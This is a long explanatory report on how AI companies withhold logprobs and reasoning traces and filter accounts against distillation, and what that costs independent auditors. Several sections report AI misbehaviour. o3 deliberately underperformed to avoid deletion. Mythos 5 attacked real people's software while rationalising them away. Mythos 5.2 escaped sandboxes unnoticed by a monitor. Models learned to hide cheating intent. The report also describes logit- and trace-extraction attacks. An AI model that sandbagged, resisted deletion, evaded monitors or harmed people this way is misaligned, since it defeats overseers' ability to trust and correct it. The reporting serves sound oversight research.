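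Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw and warned the companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The cheapest version of the attack needed both logprobs and logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. One defence the researchers proposed was therefore to refuse requests that use both.

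Neither paper gives a strong reason to withdraw logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues point out that slower versions of the attack work without logprobs, while no known version worked without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues add that other settings might leak logits too, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is.

### Which models still return logprobs

OpenAI's most capable models no longer return logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support logprobs or let users set the temperature. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprob requests to any model in the family whenever reasoning is switched on. Users cannot switch reasoning off in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which suggests that these three may still return logprobs when they answer without reasoning.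 The changelog's November entry for GPT-6.2 does not mention logprobs.

The rule is older than GPT-6. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces it to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Some GPT-5 series models did return logprobs with reasoning off, but users often got a server error when they asked for more than one alternative token.

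Developers who call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API get no logprobs either. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists a request for them as ignored and the response field as always empty.

Google reversed its position within about a year. When Dong announced logprobs for Gemini in July 2025, he wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked the day before were failing. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. Someone who appears to work for Google replied that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs. The reply does not settle whether Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released in October, returns them.

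None of these companies gives a reason in these documents, so any explanation is an inference. Fear of copying is the obvious one, since all three have an interest in making distillation more expensive. Fear that someone could steal a model's last layer is less convincing. Several Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2024 paper, yet Google introduced logprobs for Gemini 16 months later, so it must have thought the danger manageable.

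A company might also drop logprobs because they have become misleading with reasoning models. Such a model's chain of thought has usually determined the answer before the model states it. A logprob near 0 for "Yes" then shows only that the model was almost certain to say "Yes" after that chain of thought, and another attempt might lead to "No". Another possible reason is that logprobs for the reasoning itself would expose text that the company hides. The removal of the temperature setting from GPT-6 Astra could reflect a wish to simplify the product or to protect it.

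### The cost of finding rare behaviour

Suppose an auditor asks an AI agent whether it would delete a customer's files without permission, and the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "Yes" each time. The chance of never seeing a "Yes" in n attempts is (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 attempts. As a rule of thumb, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once, the number of attempts an auditor needs is three divided by the behaviour's rate.

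Measuring the rate takes far more attempts. A million would produce about 100 cases, give or take 10, because the typical random error is the square root of the number of cases. The resulting estimate would be within 10 percent of the true rate about two times in three. Getting that close 95 percent of the time takes about 3.8 million attempts.

OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. If each attempt uses 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, 30,000 attempts cost $180 and a million cost $6,000. This is affordable for one question, but an auditor who wanted to measure the rate for 1,000 questions, with a million attempts at each, would pay $6 million. Customers also pay for reasoning tokens, which would add to the bill.

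The number of requests could be a bigger obstacle than the price. A million identical requests could easily be mistaken for copying, since that is more than six times the number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

With logprobs, the auditor could send one request and read the value for "Yes", which would be −9.2. This works only if "Yes" is among the tokens the API returns. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studied models that give yes-or-no verdicts on other models' reasoning, found that a limit of 20 tokens made almost no difference. In the worst case, both verdict words were missing from the top 20 in 7 of 4,883 records. A very unlikely "Yes" could still fall outside the list even when "No" is at the top, and the auditor would then learn only that "Yes" is no more likely than the twentieth token.

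Most harmful behaviour takes more than one token, and a model can phrase the same dangerous instruction in too many ways for an auditor to add up all their probabilities. The auditor can instead ask a yes-or-no question about the behaviour and measure the probability of each answer, but an agent that answers "No" when asked whether it would delete files may still delete them when it has the chance. If the model reasons first, the auditor also has to average the probability of the answer over many chains of thought, which brings back some of the sampling that token probabilities would otherwise avoid.

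*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) shows how little auditors can now do with logprobs from closed models. It measured how much an agent's choice of action depends on parts of its input that should not affect it. On open models, the researchers could read the probability of any action they specified. Closed APIs do not provide this, so the researchers used a weaker test that asked the model whether the input supported the action. Even this test worked only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The other closed models they tried either rejected the request or returned no usable logprobs.

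### Detecting silent changes to a model

An audit is valid only as long as the company keeps serving the model that the auditor tested. Companies often have innocent reasons to change it, such as saving money by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation). Some changes are more worrying. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three occasions in 2025 when the version of Grok on X ran with altered instructions. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

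Their method for detecting changes sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the logprobs. It repeats this to collect two sets of readings, for example from yesterday and today. Identical requests do not give identical logprobs, partly because companies process requests in batches and on different machines, so the method averages each token's logprob within each set and then averages the differences between the two sets. To test whether the result could be due to chance, it pools all the readings, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

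To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. Some had received between 1 and 512 steps of extra training, while others had some weights removed or random noise added. The method could detect a single step of ordinary extra training. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while model equality testing, an earlier text-based method, did so only when half the weights were removed. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of training that uses fewer computing resources and makes much smaller changes to the model.

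The table gives their comparison with model equality testing and with a set of 100 algebra questions. The accuracy score is the chance that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | Needs logprobs | Tokens per test | Cost of hourly sampling for a year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
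| Logprob tracking | yes | 48 | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Algebra questions | no | about 220,000 | $332 | 0.878 |
| Model equality testing | no | about 49,000 | $146 | 0.670 |

Logprob tracking's advantage in cost is much clearer than its advantage in accuracy. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the algebra questions, and Chauvin and colleagues designed the benchmark themselves, with an emphasis on small changes.

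They also checked 189 real endpoints (each a specific model offered by a specific company) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect to know exactly what they are getting. No company confirmed a change. The researchers mention contacting four companies. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so it is best used to prompt a closer look.

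Few models allow this kind of monitoring. In 2025, before GPT-6, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, which offers models from more than 60 companies, returned logprobs (23 percent). In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The longer replies are only a small obstacle, because at those prices they would raise the yearly cost to less than $2.

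*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a text-based alternative for APIs that return no logprobs. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. If answers from the same source match each other more closely than answers from different sources do, the two models probably differ.

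With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test typically caught 77 percent of cases of quantisation and watermarking. It detected extra training more than half the time. It nearly always detected when someone had substituted a completely different model, but was less reliable when both models came from the Llama family. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 did not match Meta's published weights.

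This result is more favourable than Chauvin and colleagues' score of 0.670, mainly because Gao and colleagues looked for larger changes. Outsiders have no trusted copy of closed models such as Claude, so they can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) also relies on text. It sorts the answers to fixed prompts into categories and uses an API's logprobs, where available, only as an extra check. Auditors who lose logprobs can therefore still detect large changes at a price a university can afford, but they will miss many small ones.

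Copiers would gain little from an API that provided just enough logprobs for monitoring. An hourly check that uses one token of output needs 8,760 tokens a year. If a company gave every account that many tokens with logprobs, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic counted could together collect about 210 million tokens a year. That is about 1 percent of the tokens in the example answers used for one stage of training Olmo 3.

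### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Outsiders may also want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular book, benchmark or private record. In membership inference, a tester tries to infer this from the model's probabilities. A model tends to give higher probabilities to a passage it has trained on than to a similar new one. The tester averages the logprobs of the passage's tokens and compares the result with a threshold, or with another model's average for the same passage. The second comparison helps because any model would give a cliché high probabilities, even without training on that passage.

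Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.8 if it has trained on the passage and 0.5 if it has not. The average logprobs would be −0.22 and −0.69, which are easy to tell apart. Without logprobs, the tester could only give the model the preceding text and see whether it reproduces the passage. Even the model that had trained on the passage would reproduce it word for word only about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8^50 ≈ 0.000014). Text alone can therefore reveal passages that a model has memorised almost perfectly, but it misses most others.

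The standard form of membership inference needs logprobs for a text the tester supplies, including tokens the model would have been unlikely to choose. OpenAI once provided these through a setting called echo, which returned the user's prompt as part of the output. Carlini and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI stopped allowing requests that combined echo with logprobs. This ruled out the test well before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which provides no logprobs.

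Real differences are much smaller than in this example. Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that membership inference barely beat guessing in most tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. One reason is that large models train on most documents only once or a few times. Maini and colleagues showed the same year that combining weak signals from many documents can reveal whether a developer trained on a particular dataset, but this still requires the logprobs for each document. Restoring logprobs would therefore help a publisher with thousands of articles more than an author with a single article.

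Membership inference can also violate privacy. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, someone who already had a copy of one record could use the test to find out whether the person described in it had been a patient there. Developers therefore have a reason besides preventing copying to withhold these logprobs.

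## Hiding and altering the model's written reasoning

Logprobs show which other tokens a model might have written, while the chain of thought can show, in readable words, why the model answered as it did. This makes the chain of thought valuable both to people trying to copy the model and to auditors. The leading AI companies now withhold it from nearly everyone.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

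The Frontier Model Forum ranks the copying of reasoning among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. Someone copying a model's reasoning might ask it to solve difficult science problems and explain every step, then save each problem with its answer and reasoning.

Written reasoning is good training material because a student model learns from every token it has to predict. If the student trains only on the answer to a maths problem, such as 42, it learns from a token or two, which it can memorise. If the teacher model also wrote 500 tokens of working, the student has to predict all of them, including the choice of method and the final check, and it can use the same steps on other problems.

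Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, tested how the quality of a model's written reasoning affects other models trained on it. They trained small models on a larger model's solutions to maths problems, using either the original solutions or versions in which another model had rewritten the reasoning to make it worse training material. The rewritten solutions reached the right answer at least as often as the originals, but small models trained on them were up to 61.3 percent less accurate than those trained on the originals.

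The reasoning must explain that gap, because the answers can't. But the comparison doesn't show how much reasoning adds to answers alone, because bad reasoning may make a student perform worse than no reasoning would. The OpenAI experiment that O'Shei described comes closer to measuring what a company gains by hiding the text, since its students did better with a model's exact reasoning than with summaries.

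### OpenAI's decision about o1

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw a summary of the model's reasoning. Developers who used the API saw none of it, although they paid for every token. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison quotes the company's explanation, which cited user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the reasoning. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on its work. He was unhappy with the decision because he builds software on such models and needs to see how they handle his prompts.

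Within days, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was emailing users who had tried to make o1 reveal its reasoning, warning that they could lose access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, managed Mozilla's programmes for rewarding people who find flaws in AI systems. He complained that the warning got in the way of his safety testing.

One argument for hiding a model's reasoning from customers is that it helps the company monitor the model. If customers could read everything, rude or alarming passages would embarrass the company, which would then want to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. Such training rewards the wording, so a model could keep misbehaving and stop writing about it. If nobody outside the company sees the text, the company can leave it unpolished and use it to find out what the model is doing.

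OpenAI later published evidence for the central step. Its reasoning models often wrote that they intended to cheat on a task, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second model could detect this by reading their reasoning. When the researchers strongly penalized such statements in training, models could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating.

This is a good reason not to train a model's reasoning to look presentable, and a fair reason not to show it to every customer. It is a much weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor, who would be looking for the alarming passages and could agree not to publish them. Without seeing the text, outsiders also can't check whether the company has altered it.

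OpenAI was also concerned about safety, because a model may work through dangerous details before refusing a request, and anyone who can read its reasoning can see those details.

### What the companies return now

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that, as of July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned the full reasoning to customers only in an encrypted block. The block came with either a summary, as with Claude Opus 4.8, or no readable text. Willison (2026), in a blog post named after the paper, shows a request to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that returned an encrypted block and an empty text field.

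The customer's software sends the block back with its next request, which lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning without the company having to store it. The block also carries a code that lets the company detect tampering. So encryption has practical uses besides stopping copiers, but the customer holds a file that only the company can open. A developer who publishes a record of a session can't check whether the block contains a password. In August 2026 Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from all three companies' models, but the attacks stopped working after the researchers warned the companies.

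Customers can still see how many reasoning tokens they are paying for. An auditor might notice that a model spent 20,000 tokens on a simple question, but would have to guess why. A summary of the reasoning helps more, although it will tend to keep the main steps of the solution and drop asides such as "this looks like a test".

The full text isn't always easy to follow either. In a passage Willison quotes, GPT-5.5 writes "Need maybe not need" while styling a web page. An auditor with full access would have to read a lot of this or get another model to read it.

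### What outsiders lose

A model that scores low on a dangerous-skills test may lack the skill or may be holding back. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry exam. According to a note in the material, the developers would delete any model that scored too well. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. Anyone who saw only the submitted answers would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry. O'Brien writes that much of what people know about this kind of deliberate underperformance comes from reading models' reasoning.

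The written reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, in which case it may behave better than it would with real users. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 percent.

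Outsiders who can't read the model's reasoning depend on what the developer reports. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) shows how little those reports can establish. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of the transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness, a level meant to show that the awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. But cheema finds the wording of the results confusing and complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic based these scores on the model's internals, which outsiders can't inspect either. If outsiders had the full reasoning, they could at least read what the model wrote before each of those choices.

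A model's reasoning may also reveal an influence on its answer that the answer leaves out, such as a hint in the prompt, but it often doesn't. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

Even the reasons a model does state can mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation and read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the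 researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The reasoning was still valuable here because it showed that the model had explained away the victims, which a record of the attack alone would not have shown. But an auditor who took the explanation at face value would have called the attack an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

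### How much the reasoning still shows

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that announcement, adds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) had earlier recommended investing in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not last.

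A model's written reasoning could become less revealing if the model learned to control what it writes there, or no longer needed to write it. OpenAI's view of this control has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and training on model-written data can both increase this control. It also found that as models get better at basic text prediction, they get better at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

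AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on its pre-release tests of models. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. When researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

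Another experiment is closer to the position of an outsider who can't read the reasoning. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what software can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

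This experiment shows that watching actions alone is becoming less reliable, but not how many of the missed escapes a monitor would have caught by also reading the reasoning. Other results suggest that the written reasoning still reveals a good deal. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity records, their reasoning remained transparent. However, OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching.

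Hiding the reasoning therefore hinders auditors most on long, difficult tasks, where models still have to write a lot down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected. If that continues, access to the written reasoning will be less useful to auditors in a few years than it is now.

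Outsiders also need the text to check whether it is becoming less informative. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that OpenAI says it did not intend this. Korbak and colleagues, who included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to measure and report such changes. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice has developers send such a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees large AI models. The report gives the regulator the developer's measurements but doesn't give academics or journalists any reasoning to read.

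### Defences that change the text

A company could also show its model's reasoning but alter it to make it poor training material. Ma and colleagues have a second model rewrite each solution before the customer sees it. In the simplest version, they prompt this model to make the reasoning less useful for training while keeping its meaning and the correct answer. In the strongest version, another model proposes many such prompts. To score each prompt, the researchers train small stand-in student models on the original and the rewritten solutions, and measure how much less accurate the rewritten solutions make them. The model that proposes prompts then uses these scores to suggest better ones.

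With the best prompt, students' accuracy was below 20 percent on two standard sets of maths problems. The researchers tried to get round the defence by paraphrasing the rewritten solutions before training on them, and by giving more weight to the most informative steps. Both methods made the students do even worse.

The teacher's answers became more accurate, by about 3 percent on the easier problems and 22 percent on the harder ones, because the rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes. This gain probably wouldn't carry over to a leading company. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter had about 120 billion. A company that wants to protect its best model has no better model to correct it with. The students were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the experiments mainly cover ordinary training on the teacher's text.

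Those corrections are a problem for an auditor, who would be reading sound reasoning that the model never produced. The rewriter might also drop a remark about being tested, since a maths solution keeps its meaning without it. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, which would not reveal such a loss. They also designed the changes to be hard to notice, because a copier who spotted them could throw the text away. An auditor would struggle to spot them too, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any company already rewrites its model's reasoning this way.

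The same paper describes a milder use of rewriting that marks the text instead of spoiling it. The rewriter inserts a secret pair of phrases into one solution in ten. A student model trained on these solutions learns to answer the first phrase with the second, so the owner can test a suspected copy by giving it the first phrase. With 20 questions, the test identified at least 99 percent of copies and wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of other models. This doesn't prevent copying, but it leaves nine in ten solutions unchanged.

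Other defences act while the model is writing. An earlier method, Antidistillation Sampling, makes the model more likely to choose tokens that would mislead a student model. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that this method sometimes produced a correct answer after incoherent reasoning, with meaningless fragments or a sudden change of language. An auditor would at least notice that something was wrong with such text.

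Their own method aims to keep the reasoning fluent. It adds a small trained component, A, to the last step of the model, where the hidden vector h becomes the logits z:

z = W h + δ A(h)

During training, a stand-in student shows where imitation is most fragile, and A learns to shift probability at those points among tokens that were already likely. The setting δ sets the defence's strength from 0 (off) to 1 (full). Dao and colleagues report that students learned much less from the altered text, while the teacher stayed nearly as accurate and fluent as before.

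A company that rewrites finished reasoning can keep the original and show it to an auditor later. An adapter leaves no original, because the model generates each token from the ones before it, so the altered text is the reasoning that led to the answer. The company could set δ to 0 for an auditor, who would then see how the undefended model reasons. But if a customer's agent had already done harm with the defence switched on, the auditor would have only the altered reasoning to investigate.

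## Contract terms, account checks and filters against copying

Altering a model's reasoning spoils the data a copier collects. AI companies also try to stop copiers from collecting data at all by banning copying in their contracts, checking who opens an account and filtering suspicious requests. Auditors open the same kinds of accounts and send similar requests, so these defences affect them too.

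### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of other answers, replies to political questions that would pass censorship | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
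| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by AI agents | metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata matters most, because a payment card or network address may identify only a reseller. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because its post describes the evidence without including it.

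The totals are large, but they come to only about 670 exchanges per account. An evaluator who runs a benchmark of 10,000 tasks from one account sends 15 times as many. A filter based only on volume per account would therefore flag the evaluator before the average account in these campaigns. Anthropic has to link accounts to detect a campaign, and in DeepSeek's case it did so through shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing.

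### How much does copying explain?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the three companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. CNAS argues that even a third of the three companies' total would be orders of magnitude larger than DeepSeek's figure.

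A third of the total tokens would be roughly 8 to 21 times as large as the R1 dataset, but the companies did not take equal shares. By Lambert's method, DeepSeek's exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax's come to 130 billion or more, far more than the dataset.

Token counts can't measure how much the data improved anyone's model. The most direct evidence CNAS cites is a limited set of measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks. The rest is circumstantial. CNAS reasons that companies in such a competitive market would not invest in copying unless it benefited them, and quotes a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts.

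CNAS concedes that measuring the effect of copying properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which could mean that those skills are easiest to copy, or that Chinese companies put most of their effort into them. CNAS still considers the evidence sufficient for governments to act.

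Lambert accepts that some Chinese labs abuse American APIs, but in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* he objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because distillation is standard practice in the industry. The Olmo models he helped build learned partly from closed models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." Lambert would call the Chinese campaigns jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) or abuse. He fears that rules against distillation in general would mostly hurt Western academics and small companies.

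Lambert and CNAS both treat authorised distillation as legitimate, and CNAS defines the adversarial kind by unauthorised access. They differ more over how urgent the problem is. Lambert relays an investor's argument that Chinese companies that depend on copying may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. In a later Interconnects post, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he writes that Anthropic's claims are not transparent enough to be fully believable. Anthropic could address that by letting an outside body examine its records. Nobody can tell whether the defences against copying justify the difficulties they create for auditors until someone can measure what copying contributes.

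### From the contract to the filter

The first defence is the contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to Lambert, AI companies have mostly not enforced their bans on developing competing models. He knows of only one prominent case before the Chinese campaigns in which a company restricted corporate accounts. An auditor who only scores Claude's answers does not break the ban on competing models, but it is less clear whether a researcher does so by training a small model on those answers, perhaps to study whether unsafe behaviour passes from teacher to student.

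Account checks are meant to keep out people who would ignore the contract. A company can compare a customer's email address, payment card and billing address with where the requests come from. Resellers defeat these checks by buying credentials and sending traffic through servers in other countries, with Hong Kong and Singapore as apparent hubs. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses. Anthropic describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced each account Anthropic banned.

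Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says fraudsters exploit most. Copiers can get access in other ways, but a student or an independent security researcher may not be able to afford the alternatives. A professor with a university address and a named project should pass most checks, but someone who has no institution or wants to test Claude anonymously will find it harder. Anthropic's post doesn't describe the new checks or give the number of genuine researchers who fail them.

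The next line of defence is a classifier, a program that sorts requests or accounts into kinds. CNAS groups the signals available to it into prompts, identity, network and behaviour. A careful evaluator can set off all four:

- Prompts that ask for reasoning or grading are useful to copiers, but also to anyone testing those skills.
- A new account under an unfamiliar name may belong to an auditor who wants the same treatment as ordinary customers.
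- Traffic from several countries may come from a test of whether answers vary by location.
- A sudden switch to a new model is what MiniMax did within 24 hours of a release, and what benchmark organisations do on release day.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) shows how such a filter can work without anyone labelling individual requests. The company keeps a reference set of past requests from ordinary customers and compares samples of it with one another to measure how much normal traffic varies. It then sets a threshold that only a small share of normal samples would exceed, and flags any new batch of requests that differs from the reference set by more than that threshold.

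This method measures how unusual a batch is, and benchmark runs are unusual too. A company could add known benchmarks to the reference set, but copiers could then use benchmark questions as their prompts. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract a model's abilities in violation of the provider's terms. Traffic is only indirect evidence of that intent.

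Once a filter flags something, the company can ban the account, refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for developers, lists two kinds of refusal that concern copying. One covers requests that could help develop competing models, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The other covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, including prompts that tell Claude to fill in a "scratchpad" before it answers. Safety researchers often use scratchpads to see how a model reaches a decision. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or reading its summary of the reasoning instead.

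Another defence protects the encrypted blocks of reasoning that customers send back with each request. *Preserved thinking*, from Anthropic, says that copiers could edit the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed. The rule began with accounts created from 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees the most abuse, and covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

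Anthropic accepts that such editing has legitimate uses, including a common kind of audit. If Claude, acting as an agent, deletes a file halfway through a task, an auditor might replay the conversation with one earlier message changed to find out whether that message caused the deletion. The auditor can still do this by dropping the old reasoning, but losing that reasoning may itself change what Claude decides. On some recent models, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. This protects private information in leaked transcripts, but it also stops one research team from continuing another's recorded session with the reasoning intact.

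### Why an accurate filter can still catch most evaluators

Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers and 500 to evaluators. Its filter flags 95 percent of the copiers, 60 percent of the evaluators and one in 10,000 of the other accounts.

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Evaluators | 500 | 60% | 300 |
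| Everyone else | 9,998,500 | 0.01% | about 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | about 2,250 |

Only 950 of the 2,250 flagged accounts, about 42 percent, belong to copiers. Ordinary customers outnumber copiers so heavily that wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them adds about as many accounts as the copiers do. If the company banned every flagged account, it would also lose most of its evaluators.

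Suppose engineers then make the filter ten times better at recognising ordinary customers. It now flags about 100 of them, and copiers make up 70 percent of the flagged accounts. But it still flags the same 300 evaluators, who now account for three quarters of its mistakes.

The company might not notice that its filter blocks most of the people who check its claims. Before the improvement, the filter wrongly flagged 1,300 of 9,999,000 honest accounts, or 0.013 percent, compared with 0.010 percent without the evaluators. The company could truthfully advertise this very low error rate. To find the problem, it would have to measure the error rate for evaluators separately, which requires knowing who they are. Staff could review 2,250 accounts by hand before banning any, and most evaluators could explain themselves, but the anonymous ones would have to reveal who they are.

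Anthropic charges customers for some refused requests, including both kinds related to copying, on the grounds that it measures low volumes of false positives there. But the rate could still be high among machine-learning researchers even if the volume across all customers is low.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of the appeals. For the previous six months, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, about 3 percent. These figures include bans for any policy violation, so they don't show how many people lost an account over suspected copying or how many of them were researchers. The higher reversal rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

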